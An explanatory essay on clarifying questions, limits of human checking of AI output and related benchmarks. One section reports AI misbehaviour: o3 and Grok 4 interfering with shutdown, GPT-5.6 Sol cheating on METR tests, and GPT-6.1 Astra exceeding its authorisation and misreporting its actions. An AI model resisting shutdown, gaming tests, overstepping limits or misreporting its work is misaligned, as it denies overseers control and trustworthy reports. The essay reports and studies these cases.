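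The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI to ask questions before the coding system started work. The training reward gives equal weight to four checks: whether the questions avoid asking for what the bug report already states, whether they are specific to the bug, whether the user could answer them, and whether they ask for the most useful kinds of information. Questions that fail an early check get no credit for the later ones. Otherwise the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts the user had already given.

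| Who asked | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

The gap in this test is 19.2 points (41.6 minus 22.4). CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%, while GPT-5's recovered 69%. That difference is only three bugs across 250 reports, so the two models effectively tied. CLARITI is a small model, but training for this skill made up for a large difference in general ability, and it needed about two fewer questions per report.

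When Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained CLARITI without rewarding it for asking answerable questions, the coding system fixed 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than when no questions were asked. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the context with useless text. Their other figures make this less certain. When GPT-5 nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, asked the questions, they were answerable about as rarely, yet the coding system fixed 29.6% of the bugs.

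CLARITI's reward is based on which questions are useful for bug reports, but no such list exists for everyday requests. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) uses disagreement between models to decide whether a request needs a question. Several models answer the same request, and the system groups answers with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. It suggests a question if the entropy is at least 0.45. A 70/30 split is above that threshold and a 95/5 split is below it, which matches the earlier example. To choose between questions, the system simulates an answer to each and picks the one that reduces the entropy most. A single model then learns from these choices, so the others don't have to run for every user.

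Disagreement between models is a poor guide when they share a wrong default. They may all build a page with confirmed times because most clinics want that, and the entropy will be zero even if this owner wants a request form. Yang, Zhao and Dou partly address this by having another model judge whether the request lacks something essential, and a further model decide when that judgment conflicts with the entropy.

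### Training on recovered details

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents* (M R and colleagues, October 2026) trains a model directly on how much unstated intent it recovers, using the redaction test for images. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole with two birds nearby. The hidden details include the black horse and buggy on the sign, the sign's weathered condition, and the blue sky. Asking what is on the sign is clearly more useful than asking about the weather, but the model has to learn this from experience.

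Each round of training works as follows:

1. The procedure selects 8 requests and starts 32 separate conversations about each one.
2. In each conversation, the model asks the simulated user one question at a time. It gets as many questions as there are hidden details, unless the user runs out of patience first.
3. The model writes a full description of the image, and a judge checks which hidden details it contains. The share of details recovered is the reward, r.
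4. The procedure subtracts the average reward of the 32 conversations about the same request: A = r − average r.
5. It adjusts the model so that everything it wrote in a conversation with a positive A becomes more likely, and everything it wrote in one with a negative A becomes less likely.

Suppose a request has ten hidden details and the 32 conversations recover five on average. A conversation that recovers eight gets +0.3, and one that recovers three gets −0.2. Nearly all the conversations recover a detail that is easy to guess from the request, so it raises the average along with the individual scores and earns no extra credit. The training therefore favours questions that reveal details the other conversations missed.

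This also connects the reward to the value-of-information formula. The values of successive questions add up to the expected recovery at the end of the conversation minus the expected recovery from the request alone. Training on questions can't change what the request contains, so a higher final recovery means the questions were worth more in total. This assumes that the model makes nearly the best use of the answers when it writes the description.

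The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 290 requests and tested it on 78 others. They needed only detailed descriptions of photographs, not recordings of people talking to an assistant. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, the share of these details it recovered nearly tripled to 78.2%. Without questions, it recovered 13.6%, no better than before training. This is strong evidence that skill at obtaining information can develop separately from skill at guessing.

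The trained model's questions were also longer and broader. In an audit of its conversations, 31% of the simulated user's answers contained at least two hidden details, and the model had asked for most of the details by topic instead of one by one. The same number of questions therefore involved more reading and writing. This is a reasonable way to ask, but it means the 78.2% doesn't come entirely from choosing better subjects.

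The researchers trained another version with users who could stop answering at any point, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users, it recovered 65.9% of the details, less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient users.

Testing with real people is more important, because a model could learn the habits of one simulated user. A study had 76 participants and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a target picture, wrote a request for it and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wanted, up to 15. The assistant then wrote the description for the image generator. Everyone did three rounds with the trained model and three with the untrained one.

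| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity to the target, text | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity to the target, image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |

The similarity scores measure how much closer the result was to the target than the participant's first request was. The trained model's gains were about twice as large, even though participants answered fewer questions and spent less time. Its advantage was clearest when people answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered one or none. This fits the simulated results, where the improvement also depended on the model asking questions.

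It is less clear how much easier the trained model was to use. People took fewer turns with it but read and wrote more words. M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had said enough, but long questions may also have discouraged some of them. The study didn't measure satisfaction, and we can't tell from the similarity scores whether people would notice the improvement. The untrained model also had to keep asking questions until the participant stopped. Comparing the trained model with an untrained one told to ask fewer, broader questions would show how much of the benefit requires training.

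The study covers one kind of task and one small model. Unlike the clinic owner, who has no picture of the finished page, participants could look at a fixed target picture throughout, so they always knew what the result should look like and had no reason to change their minds.

The trained model was also poor at deciding when to stop. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked a patient user an average of 1.86 fewer questions than there were hidden details. Across all the tests of the two trained versions, this freedom lowered recovery by 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points. During training, the model always had to use its full number of questions or continue until the user stopped, so it practised choosing the next question but was never rewarded for deciding correctly whether to ask another. In the clinic example, it could pick the most useful question without knowing whether the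 answer was worth 0.1 of the owner's time.

### Research still needed

A model would need training with users who behave like real ones to fill in unstated intent as well as the receptionist does. Research has made the most progress here, because M R and colleagues' results with simulated users carried over to 76 real people. Most other checks against real users are much smaller. Zhou and colleagues compared their simulated user with some real interactions and hired one person without technical expertise to work through ten cases. *UserRL* reports success with real users "in certain evaluations", but M R and colleagues note that its test had only five participants and a design that might have leaked information.

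Tests with people also show how to improve the simulation. M R and colleagues' simulated impatient user stopped at a random point, however useful the questions were, but real participants answered fewer questions when the questions were better. The researchers suggest making a simulated user's patience depend on how much important information is still missing. A model trained with such a user could learn that people will answer another question if they can see why it matters. Nobody has shown that this works, or that a simulated clinic owner would be as realistic as a simulated person describing a photograph.

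Rewards for long tasks are less developed. A judge can check a description of an image almost immediately, but finding out whether a question helped with a piece of software means building the software. Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided against rewarding success at the task because it would take too much computation, with every set of questions requiring a run of up to 30 steps by the coding system. A failed run also wouldn't show which question was at fault. They instead rewarded properties that their earlier study had linked to success, while Zhou and colleagues rewarded the quality of the requirements document.

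Neither substitute measures the finished product, where an improvement may be smaller. When Zhou and colleagues had websites built from their documents, a language model judge scored them 0.656, compared with 0.338 for documents written without questions. Human judges, who scored only the sites that ran successfully, gave 0.520 and 0.453. Developers could run a small share of the tasks to the end and use the results to correct the substitute reward. They would have to repeat this whenever the coding system improved, because a better system may need different information from the user.

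Researchers in this area have paid less attention to teaching models to use the user's own context. A good assistant would check the clinic's calendar before asking how long appointments last. In the methods above, usually only the simulated user has the missing facts, so a model can't learn to look elsewhere first. CLARITI takes a first step by penalizing questions already answered in the bug report, and the penalty could extend to files and old messages. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* found that such material often contains the answer. Training would need simulated users with realistic files, some of them out of date, who object when the assistant asks for something it could have looked up.

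Researchers have studied changing intents the least. The simulated users in the work of M R, Zhou, Vijayvargiya and their colleagues all have a fixed record of what they want, which makes the reward easy to calculate. Kim and colleagues' simulated user discovers preferences during a conversation, but mostly by making a vague wish more specific. Zhou and colleagues use a tree that adapts to each answer and can rephrase a question for an uncertain user, but the target document stays the same. They warn that preferences collected early in a conversation could amplify a misunderstanding and lead the system steadily towards the wrong goal.

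To train a model for users like the clinic owner, a simulated user would sometimes have to approve online cancellations, see the finished page and then decide against them. The reward would have to be higher when the model removes the cancellation button and everything that depends on it but keeps the rest of the page. It would also have to distinguish an owner who changed his mind from one the model misunderstood, because only a misunderstanding is a reason to ask more questions next time.

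## The case that output will outgrow people's ability to check it

Suppose a company makes booking pages for clinics, and one employee checks each page against what the clinic wants before it goes live. Each check takes ten minutes, so she can check six pages an hour. Designers working by hand finish six an hour, so she keeps up. If a language model raises output to 60 an hour, the company can publish only the six she checks and leave 54 unused, or publish all 60 with 90% of them unchecked.

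This problem remains even if models get better at inferring what people want. Suppose the designers got 70% of their pages right, and she caught the rest and had them corrected. If the model gets 95% right, three of its 60 pages are wrong. If she checks six pages, she will find an average of 0.3 of the wrong ones, and the other 2.7 will reach clinics, where none did before. The gap has narrowed, but more clinics receive a page they didn't want. Clinics also receive 57 good pages an hour instead of six, so the company may well think this worthwhile.

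It also takes time to tell a model what a clinic wants and to answer the model's questions, as the seven minutes per picture in M R and colleagues' study suggest.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of output that can be checked:

share checked = min(1, m + (1 − m) × V / (κG))

G is the number of items produced, V is the human time available, κ is the human time each item needs, and m is the share of checking that a machine can do. In the example, V is 60 minutes, κ is 10 minutes, G is 60 and m is zero, so the share of items checked is 0.1. If a machine could do half the checking, that share would be 0.55. If a machine could do all of it, every item would be checked, however many the model produced. The argument therefore depends on whether V can grow and how large m can become when checking means judging whether an item is what someone wanted.

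### Economic models of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for each task:

cost to automate = H / (K × (A + P))

cost to verify = w × t / S

H is the task's complexity, K is computing power, and A and P are public and private knowledge. In the second equation, w is an expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the expert's experience. If a booking page crashes, the mistake shows at once, but a cancellation rule that annoys patients may take months to cause complaints. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay as a cost because someone is responsible for the mistake until it is discovered.

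As computing power grows, the cost of automating a task falls towards zero, while the cost of verifying it stays the same. More and more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to release the unchecked work anyway, because they keep the profit while others bear part of the harm. Much of this output would meet every measured target and still not be what anyone intended.

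Much of this conclusion follows from the form of the equations. Computing power appears only in the first, so verification is bound to fall behind unless experts gain experience faster than their wages rise. Catalini and colleagues discuss tools that would make checking cheaper, but if software can do part of the checking, computing power should appear in both equations. They also predict that experience will shrink, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that models are taking over. Gan makes a similar prediction and says it remains untested.

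Even someone with time to check may decide not to. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. In their standard example, success is worth 8 to the worker, failure costs 6, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose working by hand also takes effort worth 2.5, and this worker can't spot the system's mistakes. The expected values are then:

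| Choice | Calculation | Value to the worker | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 | 2.0 | 75% |
| Delegate to a system that is right 50% of the time | 8 × 0.50 − 6 × 0.50 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Delegate to a system that is right 65% of the time | 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 | 3.1 | 65% |

With the weaker system, the worker keeps working by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. When the system's success rate rises to 65%, the worker delegates, and the success rate of the work drops to 65%. The effort saved outweighs the extra failures for the worker, so this happens even when the worker is careful and judges the system accurately.

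Saving effort by accepting a worse result harms someone only if the worker and the person who needs the result are different people. A clinic owner who makes his own page has chosen the outcome he prefers, as long as he knows how reliable the system is. If his receptionist makes it for him, she saves the effort and he gets the worse page.

### Evidence from software

Software developers leave a record of nearly every step of their work. They save changes in small bundles called *commits*. To propose a larger change, they submit a *pull request*, which a colleague usually reviews before someone merges it into the program. From time to time they publish a *release* for users.

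*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who had started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on a task alone. Using all of them increased a developer's commits by 180%, but increased the number of projects they worked on by only 50% and their releases by only 30%.

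To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues assume that each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort. Their estimates imply that more of one makes up for very little of the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If the two have equal weight, the relationship is

output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × effort^−3)^(−1/3)

Starting from 1 unit of each, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

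The human effort in this model includes checking, coordinating with other developers and deciding what is worth publishing, and some of the extra code may not deserve a release. The figures for finished apps are also hard to interpret. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps might be poor, or people might not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell which from their data. An app can also be what its developer wanted and still have no users, so low use is weak evidence of a gap.

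More direct evidence about checking comes from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target of doubling each engineer's merged pull requests with AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so it is a favourable case.

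| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level. Part of that rise also occurred among developers whose AI use had not changed, so the main estimate in He et al. of the effect of using AI is smaller, at about 1.5 times.

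The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so about nine times as many pull requests went unreviewed. People reviewed more pull requests than before, but mostly by approving them without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, while their approvals without comment doubled.

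If human review had been catching serious faults, its decline should have caused trouble later, but he and his colleagues found little sign of that. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. The best evidence against the pessimistic view is that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change did not rise, even though the company let far more work through without human review.

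He and colleagues call these measures coarse and say they miss many defects, service failures and later maintenance problems. They are even coarser as measures of what a customer wanted but didn't say. Developers reverse a change that breaks something, but they may well keep a working feature that isn't quite what the customer asked for. A colleague reviewing the code may not know what the customer asked for either.

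Other studies of review are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind of pull request, including those without detectable AI use. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, though the people who submitted them may still have read the code carefully.

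Checking capacity can grow if an institution insists on it. Gan reports that ICLR, a machine learning conference, has maintained about four reviews per submitted paper since 2021. But since 2022 the reviews have become shorter and the reviewers less confident, so the number of reviews may overstate how much checking reviewers did.

Much of the burden may also fall on people who never used the model. *AI Debt* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that users who don't check their AI-written work leave the checking to the judges, teachers and colleagues who receive it. Studies that measure only the user's output would miss this burden. Surveys that ask employees about poor AI-written work are meant to measure it, but employees often have to guess which work came from a model, and a vendor that runs such a survey may also sell a product to fix the problem.

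### Passing the check without doing what the user meant

A model may also understand what the user wants and do something else. Developers train models on many tasks that a computer can score, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. A program that passes the tests without doing what the user meant gets the same score as one that does both, so training encourages both equally. Training on single replies has a similar weakness, because it rewards only what the labeller can see.

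In Liu and colleagues' formula, this failure would look like poor execution. The model has the right interpretation and may have the skill to act on it, but another result scored better in training. Better prediction and clarifying questions wouldn't help, because the model isn't missing any information.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three properties that a checker needs for this kind of training. It must accept only correct results, take much less work than producing a result, and stay reliable when a model is trained to score well on it. The paper argues that checkers with all three exist only where formal rules determine whether a result is correct, as in mathematical proofs, running programs and games. Even a program that does everything in its description can fall short of what people want if the description is incomplete, as it usually is for a booking page.

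The same paper simulates using an imperfect checker to pick the highest-scoring of many answers. When the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, picking from 4,096 answers gave 50.2% of the improvement that a perfect checker would have given. Training against a checker can do more harm than picking answers with one. The paper cites a 2023 study by Gao and others in which the score kept rising during training while true quality peaked and then fell.

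In experiments by Schlatter and others, which Catalini and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 solved mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down. It interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Most of the failures therefore disappeared once someone stated the intent, as with an ordinary underspecified request. The failures that persisted despite the explicit instruction are harder to explain that way. In later tests with stricter wording, xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 72% to 97% of the time. Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did, so this behaviour is not an inevitable result of making models more capable.

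In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way, and the result depended heavily on how METR counted it:

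| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's usual method puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who missed the cheating and relied on the scores would have estimated a time horizon more than 20 times as long.

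The result shows that a model can pass a check without doing the task as intended. It is weaker evidence that the model understood the intent, because METR did not report asking it what the person who set the task would accept. When a task forbade a method, the model had been told of the restriction, but in other cases it may have misjudged what was allowed. METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat.

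A related problem led OpenAI to shelve a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what it had been authorised to do without checking back. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions. Such inaccuracies make checking harder, because a user with little time may read only the model's summary.

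Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the limits of what it is allowed to do and letting it keep going when it meets obstacles. Neither report gives failure rates or says whether the limits were explicit. Users seldom list everything a model must not touch, so the model could have failed to infer some limits and ignored others. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

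### What the replies would have to show

Automated checking is the most direct reply, because it raises m in Gan's formula. It could help the employee who checks booking pages without replacing her. If a program flagged six of the 60 pages, including all three wrong ones, she could find every mistake in her hour, but if it flagged twelve, she would have time to check only half of them.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for mathematics. One step flags possible errors in a solution and another checks them, so the filter removes invalid solutions without discarding many valid ones. It worked on three mathematical benchmarks, and experts confirmed findings it made in research papers and in attempts at open problems.

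A solution to a mathematics problem contains most of what a checker needs, but a clinic's booking page does not. A second model that reads the same one-line request cannot know that the clinic gives new patients 40-minute appointments. It may also share the first model's assumptions, and Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots would give people false confidence. A checker should be more useful when the user has already stated a detail in a long conversation and the first model has lost track of it. To answer the argument that output will outgrow people's ability to check it, a checker's developers would have to show that it flags most results that users rejected for not matching their intent, with few false alarms. It would also have to keep doing so after developers had trained models against it.

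Better first drafts would reduce the need for checking, but the number of errors would still grow unless the error rate fell as fast as output rose. Ten times as many pages with a tenth of the error rate contain the same number of wrong pages. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives an example in which the error rate falls too slowly. If a review agency receives three times as many applications and better screening halves its error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

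Rare mistakes are also hard to find with a quick check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a reader should trust a document that has passed one:

P(sound | passed) = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose half of all documents are sound, the rest contain two false claims each, and a reader checks five claims at random. If the reader finds no false claims, a ten-claim document has an 82% chance of being sound, but an 80-claim document has only a 53% chance, barely above the 50% chance before the check. To be 80% sure that a document is sound, the reader would have to check five claims in the short one and 40 in the long one.

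The calculation assumes that p stays at one half, but better models would raise it. If 90% of the long documents were sound, a document that passed the check would have a 91% chance of being sound. The check would add almost nothing, but the reader would need it less. Real readers can also check the most important claims first. Bańka and Chudziak's experiments used random checks by a perfect checker on claims from existing datasets, so they confirm the arithmetic but show less about how people check real documents.

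People who argue that better drafts will solve the problem would have to show that the share of results users reject after a thorough inspection falls faster than output per hour of checking rises. The inspection must be thorough because users may accept a wrong result they haven't looked at closely. *The Checking Problem* (2026) proposes measuring the share of output that a person must still inspect. A reviewer can start with the least certain results only if the model indicates which ones those are, and a model that makes the same wrong guess every time gives no such indication. This matters less for the clinic owner, who needs only one page and can spend his whole hour checking it.

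Developers can also train models not to cheat or exceed their authority. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the problems in GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

Besides a fall in detected cheating, developers would therefore have to show that it also falls on new tests the model can't recognise as tests, and that outside evaluators can still catch cheating when they know it is there. They could tell whether the model misunderstood the user's wishes or disregarded them by asking it beforehand what the user would accept, then comparing its answer with what it does. The model would also have to keep finishing difficult tasks, since one that gave up at the first obstacle would stay within its permitted limits but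 be of little use.

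## Whether models ask when they should

If better prediction can close the gap, models should need to ask users fewer questions as they improve. But if many details exist only in the user's head, even the best model has to ask, and developers would have to train it to ask well.

Asking well takes several skills. A model building the clinic's booking page has to notice that nobody has said how long appointments last. It has to ask about that instead of the colour of a button, and stop when further answers would change little. Then it has to apply what it learned by giving new patients 40 minutes. A mistake at any of these steps can produce the same wrong page, so researchers can't tell from the page alone which step failed.

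### Asking a client before building

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models ask questions on 100 software jobs from Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. Each job had paid at least $4,000. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the recorded conversations between client and freelancer and extracted the requirements that mattered, including some that the client had only implied. Two reviewers with industry experience checked the tasks for consistency. This produced 512 requirements, about five per task.

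A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run programs and edit code on its own. SWE-Clar gave the agent an incomplete request and a folder of project files, then let it ask unlimited questions of a simulated client who had the full requirements. When it stopped asking, the researchers continued from that point in two separate runs. In one, the agent built the software with no further contact. In the other, it answered questions about what the client wanted. Because the runs were separate, those questions couldn't give the agent hints for building the software.

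Li and colleagues also ran two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, with no client and with the complete requirements from the start. A task counted as passed only if the software passed every test.

| Model | Condition | Tasks passed | Requirements met | Score on the quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No client contact | 6% | 37.5% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | After asking | 49% | 82.7% | 71.8% |
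| GPT-5.6 Luna | Complete requirements | 75% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | No client contact | 5% | 36.0% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | After asking | 39% | 77.8% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Complete requirements | 71% | 91.1% | 96.2% |

The share of the gap that asking closed is the improvement it brought, divided by the improvement that complete requirements brought:

GPT-5.6 Luna: (49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43/69 = 62.3%

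GLM-5.3 Flash: (39 − 5) / (71 − 5) = 34/66 = 51.5%

These figures depend on all-or-nothing scoring, which fails a whole task for one missed requirement. The same calculation on the share of requirements met gives 81% for Luna and 76% for Flash. All-or-nothing scoring suits a client who can't use the software until everything is right, while the share of requirements met is more relevant to a clinic owner who can live with one wrong detail or easily fix it.

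Without a client, both models still met more than a third of the requirements, even though the starting files passed none of the tests for them. The models inferred a fair amount of intent from a short request and some files, which supports a modest version of the prediction view. But they finished only about one task in twenty, because a real job has several such details and a model has to guess all of them correctly.

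Complete requirements didn't guarantee success either. Luna failed 25 tasks when given every requirement and 51 after asking, so roughly half of its failures after asking came from requirements it had missed or misunderstood. The proportion was about the same for Flash.

GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks after asking, the most of the nine models tested. This score doesn't show whether the gap narrows as models get more capable, because Li and colleagues ran the other two conditions only on Luna and Flash. Asking would leave Astra 8 points short if it would pass 75% with complete requirements, but 28 points short, slightly more than Luna, if it would pass 95%.

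Luna with complete requirements (75%) also passed more tasks than Astra did after asking questions (67%). The 95% interval for Astra's score runs from 58% to 76%, so Astra might score higher than Luna in another sample. But in the standard test, Astra cost about $5.39 per task and Luna about $0.10. For these clients, writing down everything they wanted would have helped about as much as paying for Astra.

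The test probably makes asking look easier than it is in practice, partly because the prompt told the agents to ask about missing agreements. It also told them to keep to one topic at a time, suggest options where useful, and treat existing code as evidence, but not proof, of what the client wanted. These rules are sensible, but someone who types a single line to an assistant will not usually have written them.

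Second, the client was a language model that always replied and never showed annoyance, but some of its replies were wrong. A reviewer model checked its replies to 4,418 questions and sent back 561, of which 46.0% went from wrong to right. Without the reviewer, at least 258 wrong answers, about 6% of the total, would have reached the agents. Luna was the client, the reviewer and the judge of the quiz, so in one of the two full comparisons the same model both asked and answered the questions.

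### Noticing without being told

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a way to ask for help and let them decide when to use it. Commercial coding tools already work this way. Claude Code, for example, has a function for asking the user questions.

The researchers took 300 existing tasks, half of them database queries and half changes to large software projects. They put three to five *blockers* into each task. A blocker is a gap or contradiction that the agent has to resolve to finish the job. For example, one database task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, but it doesn't specify how quick a stop must be. The agent can send a question to a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing fact if the question is about a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

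Other benchmarks also let agents ask questions. According to Li and colleagues, Ambig-SWE removes information from software bug reports and measures how much of it an agent recovers by questioning a simulated reporter. Trinh and colleagues also count useless questions, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that found four of five blockers by asking 50 questions would get a combined score of 14.5%.

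In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Task | Passed with full information | Passed when it could ask | Blockers resolved | Useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
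| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the two GPT models, which did equally well on database queries when they had full information. When they had to ask for what was missing, one passed more than three times as many tasks as the other, so being good at the work evidently doesn't make a model good at asking.

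The low pass rates overstate the problem for everyday use. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models almost always failed it without help, and they rejected any blocker that an agent could guess or look up, which removed the cases where a model should do well according to the prediction view. The results show what happens when guessing can't work, but not how often ordinary requests are like that. A human colleague might also have given helpful answers to some questions that the simulated one dismissed.

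The researchers used a language model to sort more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly failed by acting confidently on false beliefs, and giving them someone to ask barely changed that. By contrast, in 45% of the Claude Opus 4.6 failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer instead of asking.

Agents also noticed more gaps when they could explore their environment. On database tasks, Claude resolved 61% of the blockers when it had access to the database and 11% when it had only the written request. You can't tell that "overall rating" is ambiguous until you see that the table has seven rating columns. A model that asks all its questions before opening a file will probably miss gaps like this.

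Li and colleagues found that agents did worse when they could keep asking during the work. Luna passed 26% of the tasks instead of 49% when it could question the client while it wrote code, and Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. This is compatible with the earlier result, because their standard procedure already let the agent inspect the project files before it finished asking. Inspecting the material helps an agent see what is missing, but building on it too early seems to do harm. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers, which fits the finding that they also did worse on the quiz when they asked as they went.

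Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask questions. It received 0.3 for each question that found a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of blockers found. Leaving the final reward aside, a question with probability p of finding a blocker has an average reward of 0.3p − 0.1(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 25%. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked better questions and had a higher pass rate on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database queries also helped with software tasks, and vice versa. This supports the view that conversation training will work, though the fixed rewards and penalties don't account for how much the user minds answering.

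### Choosing questions and stopping

A model might notice that a request is vague and still ask poor questions. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well models ask, using requests for 341 games, small apps and websites. The requests averaged 13 tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, and the full descriptions behind them averaged 193 separate requirements. The model questioned a simulated user for up to 20 rounds and then wrote out the requirements. Because the procedure called for questions, the study doesn't show whether models would have asked on their own.

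Each requirement scored 1 if the model's document covered it, 0 if the document omitted it and −1 if the document contradicted it. The averages cover three kinds of user: one who answered precisely, one who stayed vague and one who changed their mind.

| Model | Questions that settled a requirement | Requirements settled per question | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 0.65 | 0.727 |
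| Claude Opus 5 | 27.7% | 1.01 | 0.577 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26.6% | 1.04 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% | 1.05 | 0.498 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% | 1.70 | 0.357 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.3% | 1.64 | 0.282 |

The models' ranking by requirements settled per question is almost the reverse of their ranking by document score. This is partly because some models kept asking for longer, and a long run of questions that settle little lowers the average. With vague users, GPT-5.6 Sol typically went on for 14 or 15 rounds, while Gemini stopped after two or three. But with the precise user, both stopped after two or three rounds, and Gemini still settled more requirements per question than GPT-5.6 Sol (3.5 against 1.4) and wrote a lower-scoring document (0.442 against 0.842).

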